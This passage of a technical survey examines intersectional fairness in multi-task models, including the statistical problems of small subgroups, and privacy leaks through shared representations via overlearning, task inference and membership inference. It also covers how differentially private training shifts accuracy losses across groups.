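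*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) lists every combination of the sensitive attributes and trains on all of them at once. It computes each subgroup's rate of positive predictions, its true-positive rate or both, using a smooth approximation that training can adjust. The fairness loss is the average difference over all pairs of subgroups. If four subgroups have rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the six differences average 16.7 percentage points.

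At each training step, APFEx has to choose how much weight to give the prediction loss and the fairness loss, and it switches between three strategies:

- If one update can improve both losses, it uses the same shortest weighted average of gradients as MGDA.
- If one loss is improving more slowly, it gives that loss more weight.
- If training stalls, it tries random weights in the hope of finding a better trade-off.

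Averaging the differences between pairs of subgroups can hide one badly treated subgroup. For example, 56 subgroups form 1,540 pairs, and each subgroup is in only 55 of them. If 55 subgroups had the same approval rate and the last had a rate 30 percentage points lower, the average difference would be about 1 point.

Mondal and colleagues tested APFEx on Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a heart-disease dataset and CelebA. On the four tabular datasets, the versions trained on subgroups had fairness gaps of exactly zero in every run, almost certainly because they gave everyone the same answer. On COMPAS, two versions had an accuracy of 45.8 per cent and the third 54.2 per cent. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if some models always answered yes and others always no. The heart-disease figures (42.4 and 57.6 per cent) follow the same pattern. On Adult, accuracy was 76.0 per cent, about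 the share of people in that dataset who earn $50,000 or less.

Mondal and colleagues prove that APFEx converges to a Pareto-stationary model, but that model could still give everyone the same answer. A model that does so has the lowest possible fairness loss, so it counts as Pareto stationary.

The CelebA results are more informative. The task was to predict "Smiling", with gender and hair colour as sensitive attributes. An ordinary model was 85.9 per cent accurate, with fairness gaps of about 20 points. APFEx was 84.9 per cent accurate, with a true-positive-rate gap of 0.6 points and a demographic-parity gap of 2.5 points. M-MAMO, an older method that treats each attribute separately, did nearly as well, with 84.2 per cent accuracy and gaps of 0.7 and 3.4 points. APFEx's advantage may be larger than these figures show, because Mondal and colleagues appear to have scored M-MAMO on single-attribute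 gaps, which are never larger than subgroup gaps. But the test covered only one task, and protecting two attributes is much easier than protecting dozens of subgroups.

### What small subgroups do to a measured gap

Two sexes, four races and seven age bands make 2 × 4 × 7 = 56 subgroups, so a model with 40 tasks would have 2,240 subgroup rates to check. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for a European audit in which nine ethnic backgrounds, 12 nationalities, three genders and three yes-or-no attributes make 2,592 subgroups, before age is included.

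As the number of subgroups grows, each contains fewer people and its measured rate becomes less reliable. For a measured rate p among n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. If a lender approves 30 per cent of a subgroup, the interval is about 28 to 32 per cent when the subgroup has 1,400 people, 21 to 39 per cent when it has 100, and 10 to 50 per cent when it has 20.

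The largest difference between subgroups is especially misleading because it compares the highest measured rate with the lowest, and chance tends to push these apart. Suppose the lender's true approval rate is 30 per cent for every subgroup, so any measured gap is due to chance. If an auditor divides 5,600 applicants into four equal subgroups, the measured gap will be about 2.5 points on average. If the auditor divides the same people into 56 subgroups of 100, it will be about 21 points. With 20 people in each of the 56 subgroups, it will be about 46 points. A model can therefore look much less fair just because an auditor checked more attributes.

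The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails for very small subgroups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, trained a model on the Adult data to predict high incomes and compared each subgroup's rate of positive predictions with everyone else's. The table shows 95 per cent intervals for the difference, in percentage points.

| Group | People | Usual formula | Bayesian method |
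|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The usual formula gives its narrowest interval for the group with only two people. The model predicted a low income for both girls, so p is zero and the formula treats their rate as known exactly. Resampling the data many times (bootstrapping), a common alternative, gave the same misleading interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and then updates on the data, so it gives a very wide interval for two people. With hundreds of people, the formula and the Bayesian method give nearly the same interval. Ferrara and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method whenever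 any of the four counts (positive and negative predictions, inside and outside the subgroup) is below 30.

Some subgroups are too small for any test to show that they are at a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, at least nine people in a subgroup of ten must be refused before the difference is statistically significant. If it refuses 90 per cent of applicants, a subgroup must have at least 35 people, all of them refused, for the difference to be significant, because all 35 would be refused about 2.5 per cent of the time without any discrimination.

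### Judging small subgroups

Kearns and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. The weighted gaps are much easier to estimate, so the data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially. But Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups, which are often the ones fairness rules are meant to protect. If a model is 70 points less accurate for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data, the weighted gap is only 0.7 points, and the model would pass a 1-point limit. If the developer collected more data and the group's share rose to 20 per cent, the same 70-point gap would be weighted to 14 points and the model would fail, so the rule discourages collecting data about minorities.

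Another approach is to pull each small subgroup's estimate towards the average. *MESD* (2026) does this when measuring whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable across subgroups. Suppose the overall approval rate is 30 per cent, and the auditor gives that average as much weight as ten people. If the lender refuses both members of a two-person subgroup, the subgroup's estimated approval rate is 3/12, or 25 per cent, instead of zero. This avoids a false alarm but could hide real discrimination. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that a related measure becomes uninformative with many attributes because it depends on the auditor's starting assumption.

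The software toolbox *meval* (2025) has a simpler solution. It lets users set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of attributes to combine, and reports a confidence interval with every result. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the toolbox does not evaluate the smallest subgroups.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest testing whether a model works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. The optimist's version of their test assumes that the model is good enough unless the data show otherwise, and the pessimist's version assumes that it is not good enough until the data show that it is. If a model is 70 per cent accurate on a subgroup of 20 people, it passes the optimist's test for any required accuracy up to about 87 per cent, but passes the pessimist's only up to about 53 per cent. Under the optimist's test, a developer could benefit from having too little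 data to detect a problem. The pessimist's test seems better for high-stakes decisions, although a good model could fail it because too few people from a subgroup were tested.

### Training only on gaps the data can confirm

Small subgroups also cause problems in training, because a penalty on measured gaps can push a model to correct differences that are only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalizes the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. This part, called the significant excess, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. With the Bayesian intervals above, the excess is 11.5 points for white women over 65 and zero for the 12 Asian or Pacific Islander men.

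During training, SAFER estimates how large a gap chance could produce in each subgroup and uses that size as a threshold, applying almost no penalty to smaller gaps. It treats the threshold as fixed within each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its estimates more uncertain. It also applies a small penalty to every gap, so training doesn't stop as soon as the gaps approach the threshold.

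The experiments with SAFER used single-task models on five tabular datasets and measured prediction error and fairness but not privacy. The hardest test used 4,522 people from the Adult data, divided into 228 subgroups that averaged about 20 people each, of whom about five had high incomes. For each method, the paper reports the lowest error among models that cut the average significant excess in true-positive-rate gaps by at least half. This favours SAFER somewhat, because SAFER trains on the same fairness measure. SAFER had the lowest error on all five datasets. On Adult its log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.383, against 0.411 for an ordinary penalty on squared gaps. On German credit the two were practically tied (0.535 and 0.536).

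German credit provides the best evidence that the threshold itself matters, although almost none of the gaps there were statistically significant. Under a strong fairness penalty, SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53 with the threshold but rose to about 0.69 without it, which is what a model would score by giving everyone a 50 per cent chance of repaying. On COMPAS, removing the threshold made no difference, so SAFER's advantage there came from other parts of the method.

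SAFER doesn't correct for testing many subgroups at once, so at the 95 per cent level about 11 of 228 fairly treated subgroups would appear to have a real gap by chance. A more serious problem is that SAFER does very little to correct real discrimination against a subgroup too small for the gap to be statistically significant. More data about that subgroup would help, but collecting it means holding more sensitive records about people who may be easy to identify because there are so few of them.

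## What can a shared model reveal about the people and tasks behind it?

Serving small subgroups well requires more data about their members, and a trained model can disclose some of that data. In a multi-task model, much of the risk comes from the representation, which developers often treat as safer to share than raw data. For example, a phone may turn a photograph into a representation and send only that to a server. Organizations that train a model together may share the encoder but keep their data and task heads private.

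A shared representation has to contain the information needed for every task. If a face model's heads predict smiling, age band and attractiveness well, anyone who obtains the representation can predict all three with an equally simple classifier. An encoder built only to detect smiles could in principle discard age, but one that also serves an age head has to keep it. An app that uses this shared encoder only to detect smiles therefore still produces a representation that reveals the person's age band.

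### Overlearning

Representations also reveal traits that no head predicts. Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this effect overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a model for one task, then trained a classifier to infer a different trait from the model's representations. The table compares that classifier's accuracy (%) with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

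| The model's task | Inferred trait | Guessing | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Gender from a face (FaceScrub) | Which of 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9 | 38.5 |
| Mortality risk from medical records | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 |

Correlated labels can't explain the UTKFace result, because gender and race are almost uncorrelated there (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). Song and Shmatikov also trained gender models on faces of a single race, and the classifier still correctly inferred the race of new faces about 61 to 62 per cent of the time. They found that the early layers of gender and race models learn very similar features. A network apparently needs general facial features to tell men from women, and those features also help distinguish races and individuals.

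Song and Shmatikov tested only models trained on one task. Training an encoder on several tasks favors general features more strongly, so such an encoder probably overlearns at least as much.

Recent studies find the same kind of leak in models that recognize people. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that identify users by their gaze, voice, typing or walk. Classifiers trained on the models' representations inferred gender with 86 and 95 per cent accuracy for the two voice models, but only 61 to 69 per cent for the typing models. The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 50 per cent, which overstates the weaker leaks. One typing dataset has 60 men and 39 women, so always guessing "man" would be right about 61 per cent of the time, and the classifiers reached only 67 and 69 per cent on it. The evidence is much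 stronger for faces. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) inferred gender from ordinary face-recognition representations with about 96 per cent accuracy, averaged over women and men.

### Inferring whole tasks

Abascal and colleagues asked whether the representation also reveals which tasks the developers trained on. They framed the question as a game in which a developer trains an encoder on a set of tasks. A referee tosses a coin to pick either one of those tasks or a new one, and gives an adversary a batch of inputs from it. The adversary runs the inputs through the encoder and guesses from the representations whether the task was used in training. The adversary never sees the heads or the encoder's parameters, and doesn't need to train substitute models to practise on.

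The strong adversary has some of the training samples, while the weak adversary has only new samples from the same task, such as other photographs of the same person. Someone checking whether a company trained on her own photos would be a strong adversary, and a stranger with a few pictures of her would usually be a weak one.

Training tends to produce related representations for inputs from the same task, and both adversaries exploit this. A batch from a task the model was trained on therefore shows a different pattern of similarity from a batch from an unfamiliar task. Each adversary computes a similarity score for the batch and compares it with a threshold.

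In the first set of experiments, each task was one person. On CelebA, Abascal and colleagues trained an image network on 256 people with 22 photographs each and used another 256 people as outsiders. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, they trained a small language model on the posts of 128 users, with 128 others as outsiders. They also tested handwriting. In the second set, each task was to detect either one facial attribute (20 in training and 20 outside it) or one topic in Stack Overflow posts (70 in training and 70 outside it).

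The table shows the percentage of tasks the adversary classified correctly when it labelled the higher-scoring half as used in training. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right.

| Each task is | Strong adversary | Weak adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photographs (CelebA) | 80.0 | 52.4 |
| One person's handwriting (FEMNIST) | 61.1 | 53.2 |
| One user's posts (Stack Overflow) | 98.7 | 58.2 |
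| One facial attribute (CelebA) | 68.9 | 52.5 |
| One topic (Stack Overflow) | 87.0 | 85.9 |

When each task was a person, the weak adversary did little better than guessing. The risk is clearer at a stricter threshold, which wrongly flags only 1 per cent of outsiders. At that threshold, the strong adversary caught 61.2 per cent of the people in the CelebA training data and the weak adversary caught 2.9 per cent. On Stack Overflow the figures were 98.5 and 8.2 per cent. If a weak adversary screened 100,000 people to find the 256 celebrities in the training data, it would flag about seven of them along with about 1,000 outsiders. Such a search would be useless, though a flag could add a little to an existing suspicion about one person.

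The comparison somewhat favours the strong adversary, because Abascal and colleagues gave it twice as many samples per attempt (eight photographs versus four on CelebA). But it also had twice as many in the topic experiment, where its lead almost disappeared.

Abascal and colleagues explain the topic result by what the model has to learn. A head that detects posts about the programming language Python must work on posts it has never seen, so the encoder learns what Python posts have in common. As a result, new Python posts reveal almost as much as the training posts do. A model personalized to one user doesn't have the same need to learn what is distinctive about that user, although users who write about only a few topics may still stand out.

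The harm depends on what a task is. If each task is a person, a correct guess reveals that the person took part. If each task is a topic, a correct guess could reveal that a hospital trained on records labelled for a particular disease, without identifying any patient. It can't always show that the other topics were missing from the data, because a Stack Overflow post can have several topics, so a post about Python may have been included under another label.

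### What makes task inference easier

Abascal and colleagues analysed a much simpler setting in which the "model" is an average. Each of T tasks has its own centre, scattered around a common centre, and contributes N points with d numbers each. The developer publishes the average of all the points. The adversary averages its own batch and measures how far that average and the published one deviate from the common centre in the same direction.

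If the task wasn't in the data, the expected score is zero. If it was, the expected score is

weak adversary: (d/T) · b

strong adversary: (d/T) · (b + w/N),

where b is the variance between the tasks' centres and w is the variance of the points within a task. The published average leans slightly towards the centre of every task that went into it, and both adversaries can detect that. It also leans towards the exact points that went into it, and only the strong adversary benefits from this, through the term w/N.

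Suppose there are 256 tasks with eight points each, 256 numbers per point, and both variances equal 1. The expected score is 1 for the weak adversary and 1.125 for the strong one. With batches of four points, the score's standard deviation for tasks outside the data is about 1.19, so either adversary would often be wrong. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the expected scores relative to this standard deviation. More points per task shrink the strong adversary's lead in expected score, to 0.1 per cent with 1,000 points each.

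The same analysis shows that a whole task is easier to trace than a single record, because the signal from one record is about N times weaker. A person who contributed many photographs is therefore more exposed than any one of the photographs.

The strong adversary's lead on CelebA was much larger than the theory predicts, probably because neural networks can memorize individual examples far more than an average does. The experiments on synthetic data broadly agree with the theory, in that adding tasks or samples per task narrowed the gap between the two adversaries. The length of the representation made little difference.

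Abascal and colleagues also tracked Stack Overflow models during training. They measured the generalization gap, which is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, and the strong adversary's success rose sharply even when this gap was small. The weak adversary's success rose less regularly, with the difference between the model's loss on outsiders' posts and its loss on unseen posts by users in the training data. The models had therefore learned something about each user as well as memorizing particular posts. Limiting overfitting may help, but it isn't enough, because the attacks succeeded even though the models in all these experiments were heavily regularized.

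### Membership inference

Membership inference targets a single record instead of a whole task. It usually works because a model tends to be more accurate and confident on records it was trained on. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, note that fairness training can increase the risk of membership inference for the disadvantaged group.

Researchers disagree about whether multi-task training increases privacy leakage. *MTL-Leak* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) attacked six multi-task architectures on two datasets and found them more vulnerable than single-task models to both membership inference and attempts to copy the model. The number of tasks and the complexity of the data strongly affected the results.

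Huang, Li and colleagues found the opposite in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026), which compared one shared model with three separate models trained on the same UTKFace photographs. Their attack combines the outputs for all three tasks. In the table, AUC measures how well an attack ranks photographs used in training above those that were not, and guessing scores 0.5.

| | Shared model | Three separate models |
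|---|---|---|
| AUC, attack on the age output | 0.778 | 0.789 |
| AUC, attack on the gender output | 0.494 | 0.688 |
| AUC, attack on the race output | 0.529 | 0.844 |
| AUC, attack on all three | 0.799 | 0.960 |
| Age error, years | 7.30 | 7.22 |
| Gender accuracy | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| Race accuracy | 62.5% | 75.4% |

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. The combined attack on the shared model did better than an attack on either the separate age model or the separate gender model. So a shared model can leak more than one single-task model, but less than a full set of single-task models together.

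The shared model was also much less accurate. A model that has learned less about race from its training photographs can leak less about them, so poor training could explain some of its apparent safety. Huang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to sharing the encoder and conclude that developers must choose between accuracy and privacy. But Wang and colleagues' joint models had almost the same errors as their separate models, so sharing doesn't always reduce accuracy. A better test would compare a shared model with separate models that are equally accurate.

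Huang and colleagues also proved that an ideal attacker never does worse with access to another model's outputs, since it can always ignore them. The same reasoning applies to the heads of one finished multi-task model, so publishing another head's predictions never makes an ideal attacker less accurate. In Huang and colleagues' CelebA experiments with separate models, increasing the number of models from three to six raised the combined attack's AUC from 0.656 to 0.782.

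### Restricting access

The simplest defence is to keep the encoder and its representations private and give users only the predictions. This blocks the task-inference attacks described above, which need representations. It doesn't help when the representations have to be shared, as when organizations train an encoder together or a face-recognition system stores a representation of each person. Attackers could also steal stored representations.

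Strobel and Shokri point out that access controls stop people from seeing the training data but not from inferring things from a model's outputs. Huang and colleagues tested a stricter limit, in which the separate UTKFace models returned only a final answer, without probabilities. Their combined attack still had an AUC of 0.775. It worked because predictions for training photographs change less when the attacker adds a little noise to the image.

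### Removing attributes

Developers can also try to remove a sensitive attribute from the representation, but no method can do this completely if one of the heads has to predict that attribute. In the face model, removing age would leave the age head unable to predict it.

An attribute can be hard to remove from a shared encoder even when no task head needs it. Song and Shmatikov trained encoders to hide such attributes from a simulated attacker. On UTKFace, this reduced the accuracy of inferring race from 62.2 to 53.3 per cent and hardly affected gender predictions, but a better attack raised the accuracy for race to 59.4 per cent. On Twitter, hiding the author's identity cut the accuracy of predicting age from 76.2 to 58.0 per cent, yet the attacker could still identify the author 34.3 per cent of the time. Developers also can't train an encoder to hide an attribute that doesn't vary in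 their data, such as race when every face is of the same race.

A developer who tests with only one classifier can also wrongly conclude that an attribute has been removed. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE, which removes everything about an attribute that a linear classifier could use. A linear classifier's accuracy at inferring gender fell from 65.1 to 48.0 per cent, but a neural network's stayed at 96.0 per cent. In another experiment, the classifier that a removal method had trained against ended near chance, while a classifier trained afterwards reached at least 62 per cent accuracy.

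The TEMPER method compresses the representation and trains it to make gender hard to predict. It lowered the best attacker's accuracy to at most 52.5 per cent, and the system still recognized 82.4 per cent of genuine matches at a strict threshold, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best earlier method. Across the methods compared, removing an attribute brought the demographic groups' false-match rates closer together but made the system miss more genuine matches.

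Some loss of privacy is unavoidable. If a representation identifies Alice perfectly, anyone who has a labelled photograph of her can look up her gender. Removing gender from the representation can therefore protect only people the attacker doesn't already know about.

The loss varies widely between kinds of data. In Khan and colleagues' tests, one method reduced gender inference from a voice model from 86.1 to 52.1 per cent and raised the identification error only from 0.90 to 0.97 per cent. Another method, used on a typing model that also took in motion-sensor data, raised the error from 12.2 to 44.7 per cent, which makes the system nearly useless. The choice of method explains at least part of this difference, because the method used on voices also cut gender inference from the typing model, from 63.5 to 53.4 per cent, and added less than a percentage point of error. Khan and colleagues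 instead conclude that gender is hard to remove from typing data because it is entangled with identity.

### Differential privacy for people and tasks

Huang and colleagues tested DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, on three separate UTKFace models. Without the noise, the combined attack had an AUC of 0.879. At ε = 635 the AUC fell to 0.550, and race accuracy fell from 76.6 to 72.0 per cent. At ε = 22.7 the AUC was 0.519 and race accuracy was 67.0 per cent, while the average age error had grown from 7.5 to 10.2 years. The noise defeated this attack, but the formal guarantee is very weak, because even ε = 22.7 allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of up to about seven billion. A stronger attack might therefore succeed.

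These budgets apply to single records. To defend against task inference, Abascal and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to each user's or task's whole contribution, though they didn't test it. They had already capped the size of each training update, a looser version of what DP-SGD does, but the attacks still worked, so the cap needs noise as well.

Protecting a whole person takes much more noise than protecting a single photograph. If a developer publishes a total to which each photograph adds at most 1, hiding a person with 22 photographs requires 22 times as much noise as hiding one photograph. Recruiting more people makes the total larger relative to the noise, but collecting more photographs of each person doesn't, because the noise must grow with them.

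In personalized models, each person's head has to depend heavily on that person's data, so a rule that hid everyone's data from every output would make the heads useless. *Private Multi-Task Learning* uses a looser rule called billboard privacy. The server publishes shared information with differential privacy, as if on a billboard, and each participant combines it with their own data to build a model that only they see. Other participants then learn little about that participant. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already warned in *Model-Protected Multi-Task Learning* that someone could join the training with a task of their own to learn about another participant's model.

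The right privacy guarantee also depends on who will use the model. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes multitask learning, which produces models for the people who took part in training, from metalearning, which prepares a model to adapt to new people. It proves that the two problems are not equivalent under differential privacy, so a result about one doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

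Task-level privacy is even harder when each task is a topic or a facial attribute. The face model has only three tasks, so hiding any one of them would require hiding about a third of what the encoder learned. Hiding the smile-detection task would also be pointless if the developer already sells a smile detector. Task-level privacy is most useful when there are many tasks and the developer wants to keep some of them secret.

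## Does protecting privacy hurt some groups more, and does fairness cost privacy?

DP-SGD made Huang and colleagues' face models less accurate on average, but the average doesn't show which people the models became less accurate for. Several studies have found that the loss falls mainly on people the model already served badly, though not always on the smallest group. Other studies have examined whether making a model fairer makes it easier to work out who was in its training data.

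### How clipping and noise affect groups differently

Ordinary training averages the gradients of the examples in each batch and moves the model's parameters a small step in the opposite direction. DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed maximum length, or cap, if it is longer. With a cap of 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same, while one of length 4 shrinks to 1. DP-SGD then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. Because no example can change the total by more than the cap, the noise can hide whether any one example was included.

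Gradients are long when the model fits an example badly, so clipping shortens them most for the groups the model fits worst. Suppose a batch has 90 people from group A, with gradients of length 0.5, and 10 from group B, with gradients of length 4. If the gradients within each group point the same way, group A's add up to 45 and group B's to 40. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 leaves A's total at 45 but cuts B's to 10, so B's share of the combined length falls from 47 to 18 per cent.

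Giving group B more weight doesn't easily fix this. If a developer doubles the weight before clipping, a gradient of length 4 becomes 8 and is still clipped to length 1. If the developer doubles the weight after clipping, one person can change the total by twice the cap, so the noise no longer provides the promised guarantee.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. They measured accuracy for each group at a stated privacy budget, but ran no attacks. Their most detailed experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with only 500 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. A random batch of 256 images had two or three 8s, whose clipped gradients could add up to a length of at most about 3, compared with about 28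 for another digit, while the noise was the same for both.

Without privacy, the network recognized 97 per cent of 8s, the rare digit, and 99 per cent of 2s. At ε = 6.23 it recognized 77 per cent of 8s and 98 per cent of 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93 per cent. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that noise alone does little harm because the unclipped gradients for 8s are long enough to outweigh it. With both steps, the average gradient for 8s still had a length of about 110 after 60 passes through the data, and a cap of 1 leaves less than 1 per cent of that. Longer training didn't close the accuracy gap between the digits. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget.

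### Faces, tweets and pretrained models

In the same paper, a network learned to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and DP-SGD reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The test set had the same proportions, so only about 83 of its 5,000 faces were darker-skinned. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error for those faces is more than 4 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A second model, which predicted age, tended to be less accurate on the smaller of 72 subgroups defined by age, gender and skin colour. DP-SGD reduced accuracy most on the subgroups that the model predicted worst without it.

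In another experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. However, to speed up training, the researchers had added an emoji that matched the tweet's sentiment and dialect to about 90 per cent of the tweets. The result is therefore mainly evidence that private training can miss a simple rule when few examples follow it, and much weaker evidence about dialect.

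The face models and a model that sorted 60,000 nature photographs into eight kinds of animal and plant all started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. At ε = 4.67, the nature model nearly matched ordinary training on the common kinds but did much worse on some rare ones. It still did well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare. Pretraining on public data therefore didn't prevent unequal losses. It may have reduced them, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't train the same models from scratch for comparison.

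Private training can also favour an unusual group. When a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts was trained to protect each user's whole contribution, its accuracy fell for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words but rose for people with tiny vocabularies. The private model mostly predicted very common words, and those people used few others.

### When the larger group loses more

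In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment and added two census datasets, Adult from the US and another from the Netherlands. The task on both was to predict income, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Group | Training examples or records | Ordinary | Private | Change, points |
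|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 6.55) | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0 | 92.0 | −7.1 |
| MNIST (ε = 6.55) | Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9 | 24.9 | −68.1 |
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 68.7 | −7.4 |
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 88.4 | −2.8 |
| Dutch census (ε = 2.66) | Men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 64.8 | −15.3 |
| Dutch census (ε = 2.66) | Women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 72.8 | −4.7 |

Men lost more accuracy than women on both census datasets, although they were the majority in Adult and half of the Dutch data. Xu and colleagues found that men's gradients were longer on both, and concluded that gradient length matters more directly than group size. Small groups often have long gradients, but a large group can have them too if its data are harder to fit.

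The Adult result has a simpler explanation, which is that the private model probably predicted a low income for nearly everyone. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69 per cent of men and 88 per cent of women in that dataset have low incomes, almost exactly the private model's accuracy for each group. Men would then have lost more accuracy because more of them had high incomes, and high-earning women would have fared just as badly as high-earning men. The Dutch result is better evidence that group size isn't decisive, because the groups were equal in size and men went from being the better-predicted group to the worse-predicted one.

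Xu and colleagues also analysed a single batch with a simplified kind of noise. For a group with n examples in the batch and a cap of C, the expected error in the group's average gradient is at most

C/(ε · n) + (average length by which the group's gradients exceed C).

In the batch of 90 and 10 above, with ε = 1 for the batch and a cap of 1, the limit is 1/90, or about 0.01, for group A and 1/10 + 3 = 3.1 for group B. Raising the cap to 4 increases group A's limit to 0.04 and reduces group B's to 0.4. Group B gains far more than group A loses, so the choice of cap affects fairness.

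Their remedy gives each group its own cap, which is larger when more of the group's gradients exceed a base level. The noise has to match the largest cap, so the other groups get stronger privacy than the budget requires. Xu and colleagues report that this equalized the losses in their experiments, but it can raise a cap too far. In the example batch, it would set group B's cap at 11, and the limits on the error would be 0.12 and 1.1, worse for both groups than with a single cap of 4.

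### Tuning and the choice of measure

Xu and colleagues' private network recognized 25 per cent of 8s, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's recognized 77 per cent at almost the same ε. The networks had the same size, batch size and number of training epochs. One difference was the learning rate, 0.01 in the worse model and 0.05 in the better one. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that private training need not widen gaps between groups if developers tune such settings on the private model instead of reusing those that suit an ordinary model.

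Demelius and colleagues tested that claim on six datasets at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the difference in accuracy between two groups (the accuracy gap) on the four datasets below. On CelebA, the task was to predict gender and the groups were people with and without glasses. The MNIST groups were again the digits 2 and 8. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

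| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private, reused settings | Accuracy, private, tuned | Gap, ordinary | Gap, private, reused settings | Gap, private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| COMPAS | 65.3 | 54.6 | 64.8 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| CelebA | 96.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | 97.8 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

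Tuning raised accuracy on all four datasets, but it removed the extra gap from private training only on COMPAS. On the two image datasets, the gap stayed about as wide as before. On Adult, private training had widened the gap by only 0.7 points, which is statistically significant but hardly matters in practice.

The harm also depended on the measure. Private training did not significantly widen the accuracy gap on the other two datasets, which were used to predict bar exam results and employment. But on the employment data, the AUC gap between people with and without difficulty seeing grew from 3.5 to 4.5 points. On COMPAS, the private model with reused settings had a demographic-parity gap of 5.0 points, compared with 26.4 for the ordinary model, but its accuracy was only 54.6 per cent, and always giving the more common answer would score about 52. Tuning made the private model useful again,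 and its gap was then 27.0 points.

These comparisons rest on five training runs each, and Demelius and colleagues did not correct for the dozens of significance tests, so a few of the differences are probably due to chance. The stated ε also excludes the privacy loss from tuning on private records, though they cite evidence that this extra loss is small in practice.

They also tested a variant of DP-SGD that shrinks every gradient by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. In the example batch, dividing everything by 4 would leave group A's gradients adding up to 11.25 and group B's to 10, so B would keep its 47 per cent share. But the total would be much smaller than after ordinary clipping, so the same noise would obscure more of it. With tuned settings, the variant narrowed the accuracy gap from 36.3 to 25.6 points on MNIST and from 9.3 to 8.0 on CelebA. It didn't change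 the gap significantly on the other four datasets, but it rarely did harm.

### How the data can decide the direction

Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, looked for the cause in the data instead of the training algorithm. They used Chernoff information, a score for how easily the best possible classifier could separate a group's true yes cases from its true no cases. A higher score means fewer unavoidable errors. For one bell-shaped feature with the same variance in both cases, the score is

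(distance between the yes average and the no average)² ÷ (8 × variance).

Adding noise to the data increases the variance and lowers the score. The table shows the formula's results for the paper's three examples, before and after adding noise with a variance of 1.

| Example | Group P, clean | Group P, noisy | Group Q, clean | Group Q, noisy | Difference, clean | Difference, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
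| 1 | 5.76 | 4.93 | 4.50 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11.52 | 0.68 | 11.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 5.23 | 2.20 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 4.89 | 2.10 |

In the first two examples, group Q's values lie close together, so the noise blurs them much more than it blurs group P's. This widens the accuracy difference between the groups if Q was behind and narrows it if Q was ahead. In the third example, Q was far behind, and the difference narrows because P had more accuracy to lose.

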